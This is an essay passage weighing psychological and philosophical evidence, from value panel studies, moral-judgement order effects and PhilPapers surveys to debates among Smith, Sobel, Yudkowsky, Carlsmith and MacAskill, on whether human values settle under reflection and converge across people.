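No one has observed what a person values after full reflection. The closest evidence comes from ordinary people as they age, from moral philosophers, and from members of the public whom researchers have helped to compare one value with another. None of them had to decide whether to remake the universe, but their answers give some idea of whether values settle down, and whether the order in which people consider the same things affects their judgements.

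### Growing older

Psychologists who track values over a lifetime often use Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which originally had ten basic values, including power, hedonism, security, benevolence (concern for the people one knows) and universalism (concern for everybody, and for nature). Schwartz arranged them in a circle, where neighbouring values such as benevolence and universalism tend to be compatible and opposite values such as universalism and power tend to conflict. In the usual questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of people who want different things and say how similar each person is to them.

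If young and old people answer such a questionnaire differently, the reason may be their age or the times they grew up in. Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, can help separate the two. For *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues questioned 270 people in their twenties three times, at intervals of four years. For each value, they calculated how well people kept their rank within the group, where 1 means that everyone kept the same rank and 0 means that earlier ranks don't help predict later ones. The average for the ten values was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four.

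If the scores follow a bell curve, a figure of 0.69 means that, of two participants picked at random, the one who cares more about security will still care more four years later in about 74% of cases. At 0.77, it is about 78%. Guessing would be right half the time. People's values are probably steadier than this, because their answers to a questionnaire vary somewhat even when their values haven't changed.

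Teenagers' values also shift. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, 465 high-school students, three-quarters of them boys, answered the questions four times between the ages of 15 and 18. Dominating others and protecting nature became more important relative to their other values, while benevolence and pleasure became less important. The changes followed the pattern of Schwartz's circle, so each student's values seem to have moved as a connected system. That fits the idea in premise 2 that values cohere, but values can change together without forming one consistent ranking.

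Researchers disagree about how long people's values keep changing. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used data from 2008 to 2019 on a Dutch panel of 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70. They found few differences between generations, and individuals' values kept changing until late adulthood. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (2022), a twelve-year study, found a larger role for generation. Its participants' values changed mainly in young adulthood. The values of people older than the Millennials changed less, and those of the oldest generation did not change.

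If people's values change more slowly with age, that might be because they are nearing a point where further reflection would change nothing, or because their lives tend to become more settled. Someone who has the same job, friends and neighbours every year has fewer occasions to reconsider what she cares about. An idealised Marta would keep encountering new facts and kinds of experience, so her values might go on changing long after an ordinary person's had stopped.

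### Expecting to stay the same

Marta may also be a poor judge of whether she has finished changing. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, and asked them how much they had changed over the past ten years, how much they expected to change over the next ten, or both. Young, middle-aged and older people all thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. Gilbert told WFDD, a public radio station, that he didn't know why. People may find it very hard to imagine being different.

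The psychology writer Christian Jarrett objected in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* (2013) that nobody had measured any actual change, and that the comparison relied on people's memories of what they used to be like. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, the same gap would appear even if their predictions were accurate. A better study would record people's predictions and question them again ten years later.

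The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a different fault in the analysis, which he called "a somewhat subtle mistake, but a bad mistake". *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), a post on a statistics blog, agreed that his criticisms were valid. Forecasts of this kind can mislead researchers about how much change people expect. Suppose Marta rates the importance of security at 5 out of 7 and knows that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it 4 or 6. Her best single forecast is 5. A researcher who subtracts her present score from her forecast will conclude that she expects no change, although she knows her score will rise or fall by a full point. Asking her directly how much she expected to change would avoid the problem.

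These criticisms leave the size of the illusion uncertain. But the panel studies measured change directly and show that it often continues in adulthood. If Marta felt sure at thirty that her values had settled, and they then changed, she should trust the same feeling less at sixty. An idealised Marta who had thought for a thousand years would also need better evidence than this feeling to conclude that her values had settled.

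### The same cases in a different order

Professional philosophers have more practice at moral reasoning than most people, so their judgements might be harder to sway. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral puzzles, varying the order within each pair. The order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. They then designed a second experiment to give expertise and careful thought a better chance of reducing this effect.

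For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was always Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops the victim through a trapdoor into its path.

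People who saw Push or Drop first judged Switch more harshly and were more likely to give both cases the same rating.

| Gave both cases the same rating | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The larger shift among the ethics professors could be due to chance, since there were only about a hundred of them. But the experiment provides no evidence that specialists were less affected. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about these problems were no less affected either.

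Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case. They had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and they typically spent 98 seconds on the first case, twice as long as the other participants. This extra thought affected their judgements, since only 39% gave both cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But it made no detectable difference to how much the order of the cases influenced their ratings.

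Wording mattered even more. In another puzzle, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. When the description gave the number who would be saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble. When it gave the number who would die, 79% did, although the outcomes and their probabilities were the same. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

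David Mandel has suggested that such answers may be rational if people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the pattern should then have been just as strong in the second such puzzle each person saw. People's second answers were instead closer to an even split.

This result matters for premise 3. One argument for a low ceiling on value relies on people's reluctance to risk a safe utopia on one star for a small chance of a far better universe. If their feelings about gambles depend on whether a gamble is described by what they would save or what they would lose, those feelings are a poor guide to how much Marta values the rest of the universe.

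There is less evidence that the order of cases affects general principles. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than doing so as a side effect of saving them. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after the other. That result did not replicate in the later experiment, where the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference well within chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did find that philosophers who had seen Push answered differently from those who had seen Drop when asked whether it is better or worse to harm someone face to face.

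The effect of order on judgements about particular cases has held up better. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, reports that later research has confirmed it. In a large survey of philosophers in 2020, about 89% of those who gave a definite answer said they would divert a runaway trolley when that question came first, compared with about 78% when it followed the question about pushing a man off a footbridge. But the organisers found no reliable order effect in nine other pairs of related questions, such as whether God exists and what explains the apparent fine-tuning of the universe for life, so the trolley cases may be unusual.

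Personality, like order, is an irrelevant influence on experts. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) found that experts' views about free will were related to their personalities. If that is true of Marta as well, examining the cases in every possible order would remove only one source of arbitrariness, because she would still have the same temperament.

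### Eleven years of philosophy

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, has surveyed philosophers twice, in 2009 and 2020. In the first survey, 931 philosophers answered 30 questions (Bourget and Chalmers 2014). The second had 100 questions, and 1,785 philosophers took part, or 23% of those invited. Most respondents worked in English-speaking countries and belonged to one philosophical tradition, so they represent only a small part of the world's thinking about values.

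In the 2020 survey, about 31% of respondents accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. About 32% favoured deontology, which gives duties and rights weight independent of consequences, and 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Respondents could choose more than one view. These figures are limited evidence of whether respondents would want to remake the universe, because a consequentialist may have only satiable values and a deontologist may object only to certain ways of filling the universe.

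The survey also asked about the experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked without your knowing they weren't real. About 77% would not enter it and 13% would. Only 13% favoured the view that a person's wellbeing consists entirely of her experiences, while 53% thought several different things are good for people. These answers count against total hedonism, but not against every linear value. Someone could refuse the machine because she cares about real friendships, and still want a trillion planets full of people who have them.

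Of the philosophers surveyed, 45% said they would choose immortality and 41% said they would not. Hornsey and colleagues found less desire to live for ever among the public, but they asked a different question, so the gap may have nothing to do with philosophical training. In the same survey of philosophers, 51% rejected a human-centred environmental ethics and 42% accepted one. Many reflective people may therefore value nature for its own sake, which is the kind of concern that would have to be overcome for premise 4 to hold. The survey did not measure how much they would give up for nature.

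PhilPapers can also compare the answers of some people who took both surveys. The table shows the percentage who chose only one theory.

| Same respondents | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Deontology | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Other answers | 31.8% | 36.8% |

Some of the drift towards "other" probably occurred because the 2020 questionnaire made it easier to endorse several views at once. To allow for this, PhilPapers calculates a "swing", the change in an answer's popularity compared with the average change for all answers to that question. Consequentialism lost 4.0 points on this measure and virtue ethics gained 4.4. The largest swing on any question, 5.9 points, was towards leaving the runaway trolley on its course. Most swings were below 2 points.

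Many individuals could have changed their minds even where the totals moved little. If 15% of respondents had given up consequentialism and another 15% had adopted it, the total would have stayed the same. At least 5.7% of these philosophers stopped choosing consequentialism alone, and the true share could be much larger. PhilPapers added the questions about immortality and the experience machine in 2020, so nobody knows whether views on those had changed.

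The survey therefore suggests that philosophers' views as a group do not usually change much over a decade of further work, and that philosophers remain divided. Each of the main ethical theories has substantial support among people who know the arguments for all of them. These people may have reached stable views through careful thought, or they may have built careers on defending positions they took as students. Marta might find it easier to change her mind if she had no reputation to protect.

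### Judging which value is wiser

Marta could also take small steps, comparing two values at a time and asking whether moving from one to the other would make her wiser. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tested a method like this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), looking for values that could guide AI systems' behaviour. Their participants were 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation.

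Each participant chose one of three difficult requests that a chatbot might receive. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework instead of spending all his time at the computer. In the third, someone asks for a description of the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The language model GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply.

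Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when making a choice, because she thinks that attending to them is part of living well. This is more exact than a word such as "honesty". Two people who both care about honesty may attend to different things, and so have different values under this definition. One looks for gaps in the evidence for what she is saying, while the other thinks about how the listener might misunderstand her. If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the interviewer might ask about choices she had made herself and what she had paid attention to at the time. About 97% of participants arrived at a description of a value in this form.

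Next, participants read stories in which an imaginary person moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count the new value as wiser if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it against other concerns. If a majority agreed that a move was wise, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values, forming a network they call a moral graph. For example, participants thought it wiser to help people put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of different viewpoints.

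The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and only one small group of arrows formed a loop. Conflicts with no clear resolution were rare, at about 4%. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and about as many thought the graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Most also reported learning something about other people's values.

This gives some support to the idea that people can improve their values in small steps without first agreeing on an ultimate standard. But the lack of circles is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs and 100 arrows cover less than 3% of them. Most of the comparisons that might have completed a circle are missing.

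The stories may also have produced some of the agreement. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results. A stricter test would give other participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite change. If most people in each group approved of the change they read about, they would be responding to the storytelling rather than the values.

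The interviews may also have hidden some disagreement. For some people, "abortion is murder" is a considered conviction about who has a right to life. Asking them what they attend to when they advise a frightened girl may reveal a kindness they share with their opponents, but it doesn't settle whether a fetus has that right. Similarly, an interviewer might find that the Marta who wants choirs and the Marta who wants empty galaxies both care about humility, and still be unable to tell them whether to fill Andromeda with choirs or leave it empty.

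### From fifteen minutes to a thousand years

The typical participant in the moral graph study finished in 15 minutes. If Marta thought for 16 hours a day for a thousand years, she would spend about 23 million times as long. The eleven years between the PhilPapers surveys are about 1% of Marta's thousand years, though the philosophers were also teaching and working on other subjects during that time.

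Values that change little in a short time may still change a lot eventually. In the worked example of Marta's concern for cosmic aims, a researcher who stopped after five rounds of reflection would have reported that Marta's values were nearly stable. Large early changes can also mislead, because someone who gives up a belief after one clever argument may return to it after hearing the reply.

It is equally hard to know whether order effects would fade. Each participant in the trolley experiments saw only one order, so none could notice that the other order might have changed their answer. An idealised Marta would notice this and might correct herself, as many people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiments did when they saw that they had broken a rule they accepted. But knowing that order affects her judgement of Switch wouldn't be enough for her to decide which judgement to keep. And if she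 had based later decisions on her first answer, such as what to study or whose advice to trust, it could have influenced many of her other values before she noticed.

The people in these studies also didn't have to live with the results of their answers. Nobody was killed or saved when someone changed her mind about a runaway boxcar, and saying yes to immortality didn't make a philosopher immortal. In the argument, Marta controls 20 billion galaxies. That much power might give her new ambitions, or it might only let her act on wishes she had always had, and a questionnaire can't show which.

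## Whether different people would reach the same endpoint

Suppose Marta and her neighbour have each reflected on their values for a thousand years, and neither expects to change their mind again. She wants galaxies full of choirs, and he wants them full of silent monasteries. If premise 6 is true, such disagreements should be rare. The PhilPapers survey found that philosophers are divided, but this can't settle whether premise 6 is true, because none of those philosophers had finished reflecting.

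### Reasons to expect agreement

People have similar bodies, genes and brains, and they all learn what to value from other people. Yudkowsky thinks this shared background is extensive. He has suggested that even a psychopath shares a moral framework with everyone else if, fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that made him care about others.

Many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill mention two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. If both learned what the consequences would be, they would agree. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought, more generally, that people who knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, without distorting influences, would come to hold similar beliefs about what matters.

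History gives some reason to hope that people's values would converge. Over the past few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, extended civil rights and improved the position of women. According to the World Values Survey, as societies industrialise and later develop knowledge economies, people tend to move from traditional values towards secular ones, and from a concern with survival towards self-expression. Most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago.

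Moorhouse and MacAskill find this evidence weak. People with very different aims agree about health, wealth and freedom because these things help with almost any aim. A hedonist thinks that only pleasure is good for people, while someone else may think that people's lives go well when they get what they want. Both favour curing malaria. But once everyone is healthy and rich, the hedonist may want to turn people's lives into uniform bliss with hardly any desires, and the other would think this made those lives worse.

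Agreement can also come from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, facing strong pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and may do so sincerely, but reflection didn't produce the change.

Moral progress is hard to judge because the people judging it got their values from the same history. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if China had had the Industrial Revolution. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit industrial economies, in which case the trend could stop once machines do all the work. There has been regress too. Factory farms didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 they were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year. Much past progress came from people who campaigned for themselves, which neither farmed animals nor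 people who will exist only if somebody decides to create them can do. The interests of these possible people are a large part of what is at stake in how the galaxies are used.

### Ten metres and a hundred miles

People have also done very little reflecting so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to two walkers who set out from the same spot. The walkers will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way each of them goes, but even a slight difference in direction will take them far apart over a hundred miles.

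How far apart depends on how they walk. If they keep to straight lines, the gap grows in proportion to the distance. If each of them takes one-metre steps in random directions, many of the steps cancel out, and the typical gap after n steps is

√(2n) metres.

Doubling the gap then takes four times as many steps. With a common pull, each walker slips 1% of the way towards the same landmark before every step. The further they stray, the more they slip back, so the gap stops growing at about ten metres.

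| Distance each has walked | Straight lines, one degree apart | Random steps | Random steps with a common pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 0.2 m | 4.5 m | 4.3 m |
| 1 kilometre | 17 m | 45 m | 10 m |
| 100 miles | 2,800 m | 570 m | 10 m |

The pull makes almost no difference at ten metres, though it makes nearly all the difference by a hundred miles. So if human beings have only taken their first few steps, the closeness of their values today is poor evidence either way about whether such a pull exists.

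The pull also has to be towards the same place for everyone. Suppose Marta's temperament drew her to one landmark and her neighbour's drew him to another a mile away. Both would have stable values, as premise 5 requires, but they would end up in different places, so premise 6 would be false.

### Whether reason supplies the pull

Michael Smith once argued, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), that we could have some confidence that fully rational people would all end up with the same desires. Such people have no false beliefs, know everything relevant and deliberate well. They aren't depressed or apathetic, and they want their desires to form a coherent and justified whole. Smith also thought that if they would not all end up with the same desires, nobody has a reason to do anything.

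Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, doubts both claims. Taste is an obvious obstacle, since no amount of reasoning seems likely to make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith answers by treating a person's tastes as part of her circumstances. He prefers beer and you prefer wine, but you can both agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a bar that serves good wine.

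Sobel replies that people have ideals as well as tastes, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, since he is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, but his opposition to cruelty is an ideal, since he wants not to be cruel even if he later wants to be. For everyone's desires to converge, people would have to agree about which of their preferences are mere tastes and share all their ideals, including those that nobody thinks binding on others, such as always dressing fashionably.

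Marta's wish for choirs could be a taste or an ideal. It is a taste if she would have been just as content with monasteries had she grown up loving silence. In that case, she and her neighbour can agree that each galaxy should suit whoever lives there. But if she thinks a universe without music would be a waste even if she had no ear for it, her wish is an ideal that her neighbour doesn't share.

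Even the agreement Smith had in mind might not be enough, because premise 6 requires people to want the same outcome, while his test is whether rational people want the same things for themselves. People who each wanted only their own pleasure would pass that test, yet two of them could fight over the same resource, whether a slice of cake or a galaxy.

Sobel sees nothing confused in denying Smith's claim that reasons depend on convergence. His preference for chocolate gives him a reason to choose it, although he could rationally have preferred vanilla. If all reasons are like this, Marta can have good reason to want choirs whether or not anyone else does. Premises 1 to 5 could then hold for her even if premise 6 failed.

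*Convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), a blog post, defends Smith's optimism by comparing desires with beliefs about what is true a priori, meaning knowable without observation. One might define a priori truths as those that everyone would accept after making their beliefs as informed, coherent and unified as possible. The post claims that we have as much reason to expect convergence in coherent desires as in these beliefs. The usual objection is that what people value after reflection depends on what they valued before it.

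Yudkowsky offers a reason to treat the two cases differently. Someone with a false belief makes predictions that fail, whereas nothing in the world contradicts a preference. This reason is weaker for a priori beliefs than for ordinary ones, because no experiment refutes a mistaken view about infinity. Still, an engineer who is bad at arithmetic will build bridges that fall down, while preferring monasteries to choirs won't make Marta's neighbour any worse at building monasteries.

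If convergence must include everyone, a single exception defeats it. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* makes this point with Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal, which Smith had tried to answer. Convergence would fail if such a criminal could be fully rational and still want to live by crime.

Parfit himself invented a stranger exception, a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains in the usual way, except for those that will happen on a future Tuesday. He would book an agonising operation for a Tuesday to avoid a much milder one on a Wednesday. In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Sharon Street defended the possibility of "ideally coherent eccentrics" like him, and concluded that what matters is contingent. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) points out that it makes a difference whether the man starts to care about his pain once Tuesday arrives.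 If he does, his earlier and later preferences conflict, and reflection might lead him to reconcile them. If he stays indifferent all day, he has no such conflict, and coherence alone gives him no reason to change.

Someone could have an equally strange attitude to space, and want happy lives everywhere except in galaxies with odd catalogue numbers. Such examples are good evidence that rational people needn't share the same values. But hardly any humans are indifferent to Tuesdays, so the examples don't rule out agreement among humans. Premise 6 would then depend on something people share besides reason.

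Smith has since given up his original argument, writing in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) that its route "leads to a dead end". He now starts from the idea that an agent is a being that can know the world and satisfy its desires in it, and argues that all reflective agents are subject to certain moral duties. In related work he has suggested that ideal agents would want to help one another use these abilities and avoid interfering. If he is right, Marta and her neighbour would have a good deal in common and wouldn't interfere with each other, but this wouldn't determine whether they should build choirs or monasteries.

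### Several places to stop

Facts may rule out many values without leaving only one set. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, an online essay, illustrates this with a simplified dispute from Chinese philosophy. One school of Confucians thinks people are naturally bad and need the rites, a traditional code of conduct, to improve. Their opponents, loosely called "Taoists" in the essay, think people are naturally good and that the rites make them worse. Both positions are coherent, unlike mixtures of the two. For instance, if people are bad and the rites can't help, it is unclear what standard people are failing to meet.

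Better psychology might eventually show which side is right about human nature. But if the Taoist prizes self-expression above everything and the Confucian prizes perfection, each could learn all there is to know and still see no reason to switch. In another of the essay's examples, someone who wants above all to reduce suffering could coherently conclude that there should be no life anywhere, while someone who thinks life's joys outweigh its sorrows could coherently want the universe full of it.

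Even if there are several possible endpoints, people living today may all be heading for the same one. The essay allows that American and Chinese society might develop towards the same endpoint, even if Nazi society would have gone elsewhere. But it guesses that we are close to the dividing lines between endpoints, where small differences decide which one people reach.

### With moral facts and without them

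Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that convergence is unlikely whether or not there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks.

If there are moral facts, people's moral beliefs could converge on them, as astronomers' beliefs about the size of the Sun do. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that the moral truth would strike most people as weird or even alien, and far from anything they had wanted to do. Some philosophers hold that nobody can believe an act is wrong without being at least somewhat averse to it. If so, people might avoid learning truths that would motivate them to act against their own interests, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. Other philosophers think a moral belief can leave a person unmoved. In that case, everyone might learn the truth and carry on as before, like people who agree that they ought to give more to charity but don't.

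If there are no such facts, what is valuable for Marta may depend on what she would want after reflecting. Morality would then be less likely to seem alien to her, but there would be little reason to expect her and her neighbour to reach the same endpoint. They might if there were an objectively correct way to reflect, but people who doubt that morality is objective have little reason to believe in one. If each person follows the method they prefer, they must decide how much to trust first reactions, how much to value simplicity and how far to let reflection move them from their present views.

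Moorhouse and MacAskill call these open choices "free parameters" and think many would remain even between people who agreed about a great deal. If Marta and her neighbour both became classical utilitarians, they would both want the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain. But they would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experience is best out of a vast range that nobody has ever had. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching that agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

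Their argument is about whether people with power will come to want what is best and act on it, which is a slightly different question from premise 6. Refusing to learn the moral truth would prevent that, but the idealised Marta has already learned it. People can also ignore what their idealised selves would want. A person buying a birthday present for her partner may suspect that countless years of ethical thought would persuade her to spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present. Her choice doesn't tell us what she would want after that thought. So premise 6 could well be true if moral facts exist and believing them motivates people. It is less plausible if people can hold such beliefs without being motivated by them.

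If there are no moral facts, the large number of possible endpoints matters only to the extent that people need to agree precisely. If everyone thought almost any blissful experience was nearly as good as the best one, it would hardly matter that they disagreed about which was best.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt a common intermediate view, that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. If a great future is a very narrow target, human nature seems too weak to bring everyone to it. An overwhelming argument might be strong enough, or an experience that by its nature convinces whoever has it that it is good, but either would presumably convince aliens too. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill says he is surprised by how many people are more hopeful. Some of them doubt that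 there are moral facts, yet think that even a single ruler of the whole world would have quite a good chance of creating a near-best future.

### Whether a small difference could ruin everything

Yudkowsky illustrates the fragility of value by imagining minds that each lack one human concern. A mind that had all our values except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. One that valued our feelings but not what they are about might always feel as if it were making discoveries and helping friends, without ever doing either. One that cared about discoveries but not about experience might fill the universe with knowledge that nobody was there to enjoy.

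Yudkowsky was thinking of AIs, such as one that turns every galaxy into paperclips. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why the argument wouldn't also apply to people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with one perfect experience repeated for ever, or with life in an experience machine. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, and these friends would keep their views on reflection, then giving them the universe would be, by his standards, about as bad as giving it to the paperclip AI.

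Scott Alexander suggests that people's values may look more alike than they are because everyone forms moral ideas from much the same everyday cases. All moral systems condemn stealing from the poor and approve of giving to charity, but they diverge in extreme cases. Taken far enough, Alexander suggests, utilitarianism would have us cover the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality would have us sing praises forever inside giant cubes of semi-precious stones. He compares this to the trains around San Francisco. Any line will take you from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but after that one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Carlsmith adds that classical utilitarians and those who care only about reducing suffering often think alike and read the same blogs, yet would want to do opposite things with the universe.

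This can happen to a mild degree without doing much harm. Suppose Marta and her neighbour each score a million possible uses for a galaxy. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The neighbour's favourite will score about 4.9 on his scale, and on Marta's it will score about

0.9 × 4.9 ≈ 4.4.

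Her own favourite would score about 4.9. They will probably choose different options, but she still gets about 90% of her highest available score. With a billion options, she gets roughly 5.5 and her favourite would score roughly 6.1. The proportion is the same, so a wider search doesn't in itself make it collapse.

How much value she loses with the missing half point depends on what the scores mean. If each extra point meant ten times as much value, an option half a point below the best would be worth only a third as much. A hedonist who thinks the best experiences are vastly better than the rest might accept that scale. Even then, a galaxy with a third of the best possible value would be far better than a galaxy of paperclips.

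Value collapses only if the correlation itself fails at the extremes. Writers on AI call this "extremal Goodhart", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that measures tend to become unreliable once people aim at them. Suppose a planner divides a galaxy's resources between happiness and freedom, and x is the share that goes to happiness. The neighbour cares only about happiness, so his score is x. Marta thinks neither is worth anything without the other, so her score is x(1 − x).

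| Share spent on happiness | Neighbour's score | Marta's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Marta and her neighbour agree about every choice they face as long as nobody has tried spending more than half on happiness. If the neighbour then gets control of the galaxy, he leaves Marta with nothing she values.

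It isn't clear that people's values differ in this way. Carlsmith says that anyone who makes the argument needs to explain much more fully when and why the correlation breaks down. Katja Grace, another writer on AI, objects that Yudkowsky's examples involve very particular kinds of small difference. You could equally call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but computers that have learned to draw faces hardly ever leave off the nose. People who learned their values from similar lives may likewise differ in many slight ways rather than by missing a part. Carlsmith's friends are a reason to doubt this, because they seem to lack exactly the concerns Yudkowsky considers essential.

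If even the smallest difference in values ruined the outcome, Marta couldn't trust anyone else with the galaxies. She couldn't trust her future self either, because reading a book or having indigestion might slightly change her values. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he thinks a great many people would do much better than paperclips. But he thinks the conclusion follows unless one of the argument's assumptions is wrong or human values converge. He calls convergence a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

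### Values tied to other people's

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that people's values needn't be similar if each person also wants others to get what they want. This would protect Marta only if her neighbour cared enough. Suppose he adds her score to his own with a weight of w, so that he maximises

x + w × x(1 − x).

He will still spend everything on happiness unless w is above 1, meaning he gives a point on her scale more weight than a point on his. If w is 2, he spends 75% on happiness, and Marta gets three quarters of her best possible score. A weaker concern could be enough if limited resources could fully satisfy her wishes, because he could meet them with a tiny part of a large universe.

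Another commenter imagined a world where everybody wants plenty of tasty food and nobody minds if others starve. Their aims have nothing in common, yet they would all support building a machine to feed everyone. Their selfishness does no harm as long as there is enough food, but it would matter a great deal if each of them wanted all the food there was.

Another suggestion is that people use moral theories mainly to justify their gut reactions, which are more alike than the theories. A utilitarian who saw that her theory led to rats on heroin might change the theory. This is a reason to expect more agreement than Alexander does, but it is in tension with premise 2. People who turn their concerns into a single complete ranking have to apply it to unfamiliar cases, where different people's rankings are most likely to diverge. Those who stop at a few loose principles may agree more, but their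 rankings will have more gaps.

### Sharing out the universe

Carlsmith thinks much of the apparent danger comes from imagining one person with total control. People have never all had the same values, and they can live together partly because laws, rivals and limited power prevent anyone from imposing theirs on everybody else. If Marta and her neighbour never agree on what to do with the galaxies, they could divide them.

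Moorhouse and MacAskill think bargains like this are the most likely route to a nearly ideal future. They give the analogy of a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because hardly anyone else wants them as much. Suppose most people have common-sense values and would be happy with a utopia in the Milky Way, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the utilitarians. Most people would get nearly everything they wanted, and the utilitarians would give up only about one galaxy in 20 billion.

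This works only if the majority don't much mind what happens elsewhere. In a version from Forethought's summary, environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians spread to distant galaxies. That would suit environmentalists who care about the Earth's ecosystems, but not someone who values every untouched galaxy.

People can also gain from trade if they differ about risk, or about how soon they want things. Sometimes they can use the same resources to satisfy both sides' values. If one group wants bliss and another wants wisdom, they might create people who are both very happy and very wise. Suppose a galaxy of such people was 90% as good, by each group's standards, as one designed for that group alone. If the groups had equal power, filling every galaxy with such people would give each group 90% of what it could have had from the whole universe, whereas dividing the galaxies between them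 would give each 50%.

Bargains are much harder between people with rival linear values. If Marta wants as many choirs as possible and her neighbour wants as many silent monasteries, each galaxy he gains is one she loses, and no building can serve both aims. Similar values may even make a bargain harder. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two people who both care about worship but follow different gods. Either could more easily make a deal with an environmentalist than with the other.

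Such rivalries may also become more common as people get richer. Marta, for example, wanted no galaxies for her cosmic project until she had nearly 100,000 for local goods. Until then, other people could satisfy her with relatively few galaxies, but afterwards she would compete for every one. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a bargain could therefore have very different results depending on when people make it. They also roughly guess that if one person in a thousand had altruistic preferences, such people would make up about one in a hundred of those with roughly linear preferences of any kind.

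Threats could make bargaining worse than having no contact at all. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her some of his galaxies. He loses out if he pays, and he loses out if she carries out the threat. Even a few such threats could be disastrous if suffering counts for more than happiness. Suppose it counts ten times as much, and people spend 5% of all resources on carrying out threats and the other 95% on happiness. The total is then

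0.95 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.45,

less than half of what it would have been without the threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all sides would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented this. A majority could also ban what a minority values most, or a few people could take all the power and leave nobody else to bargain with.

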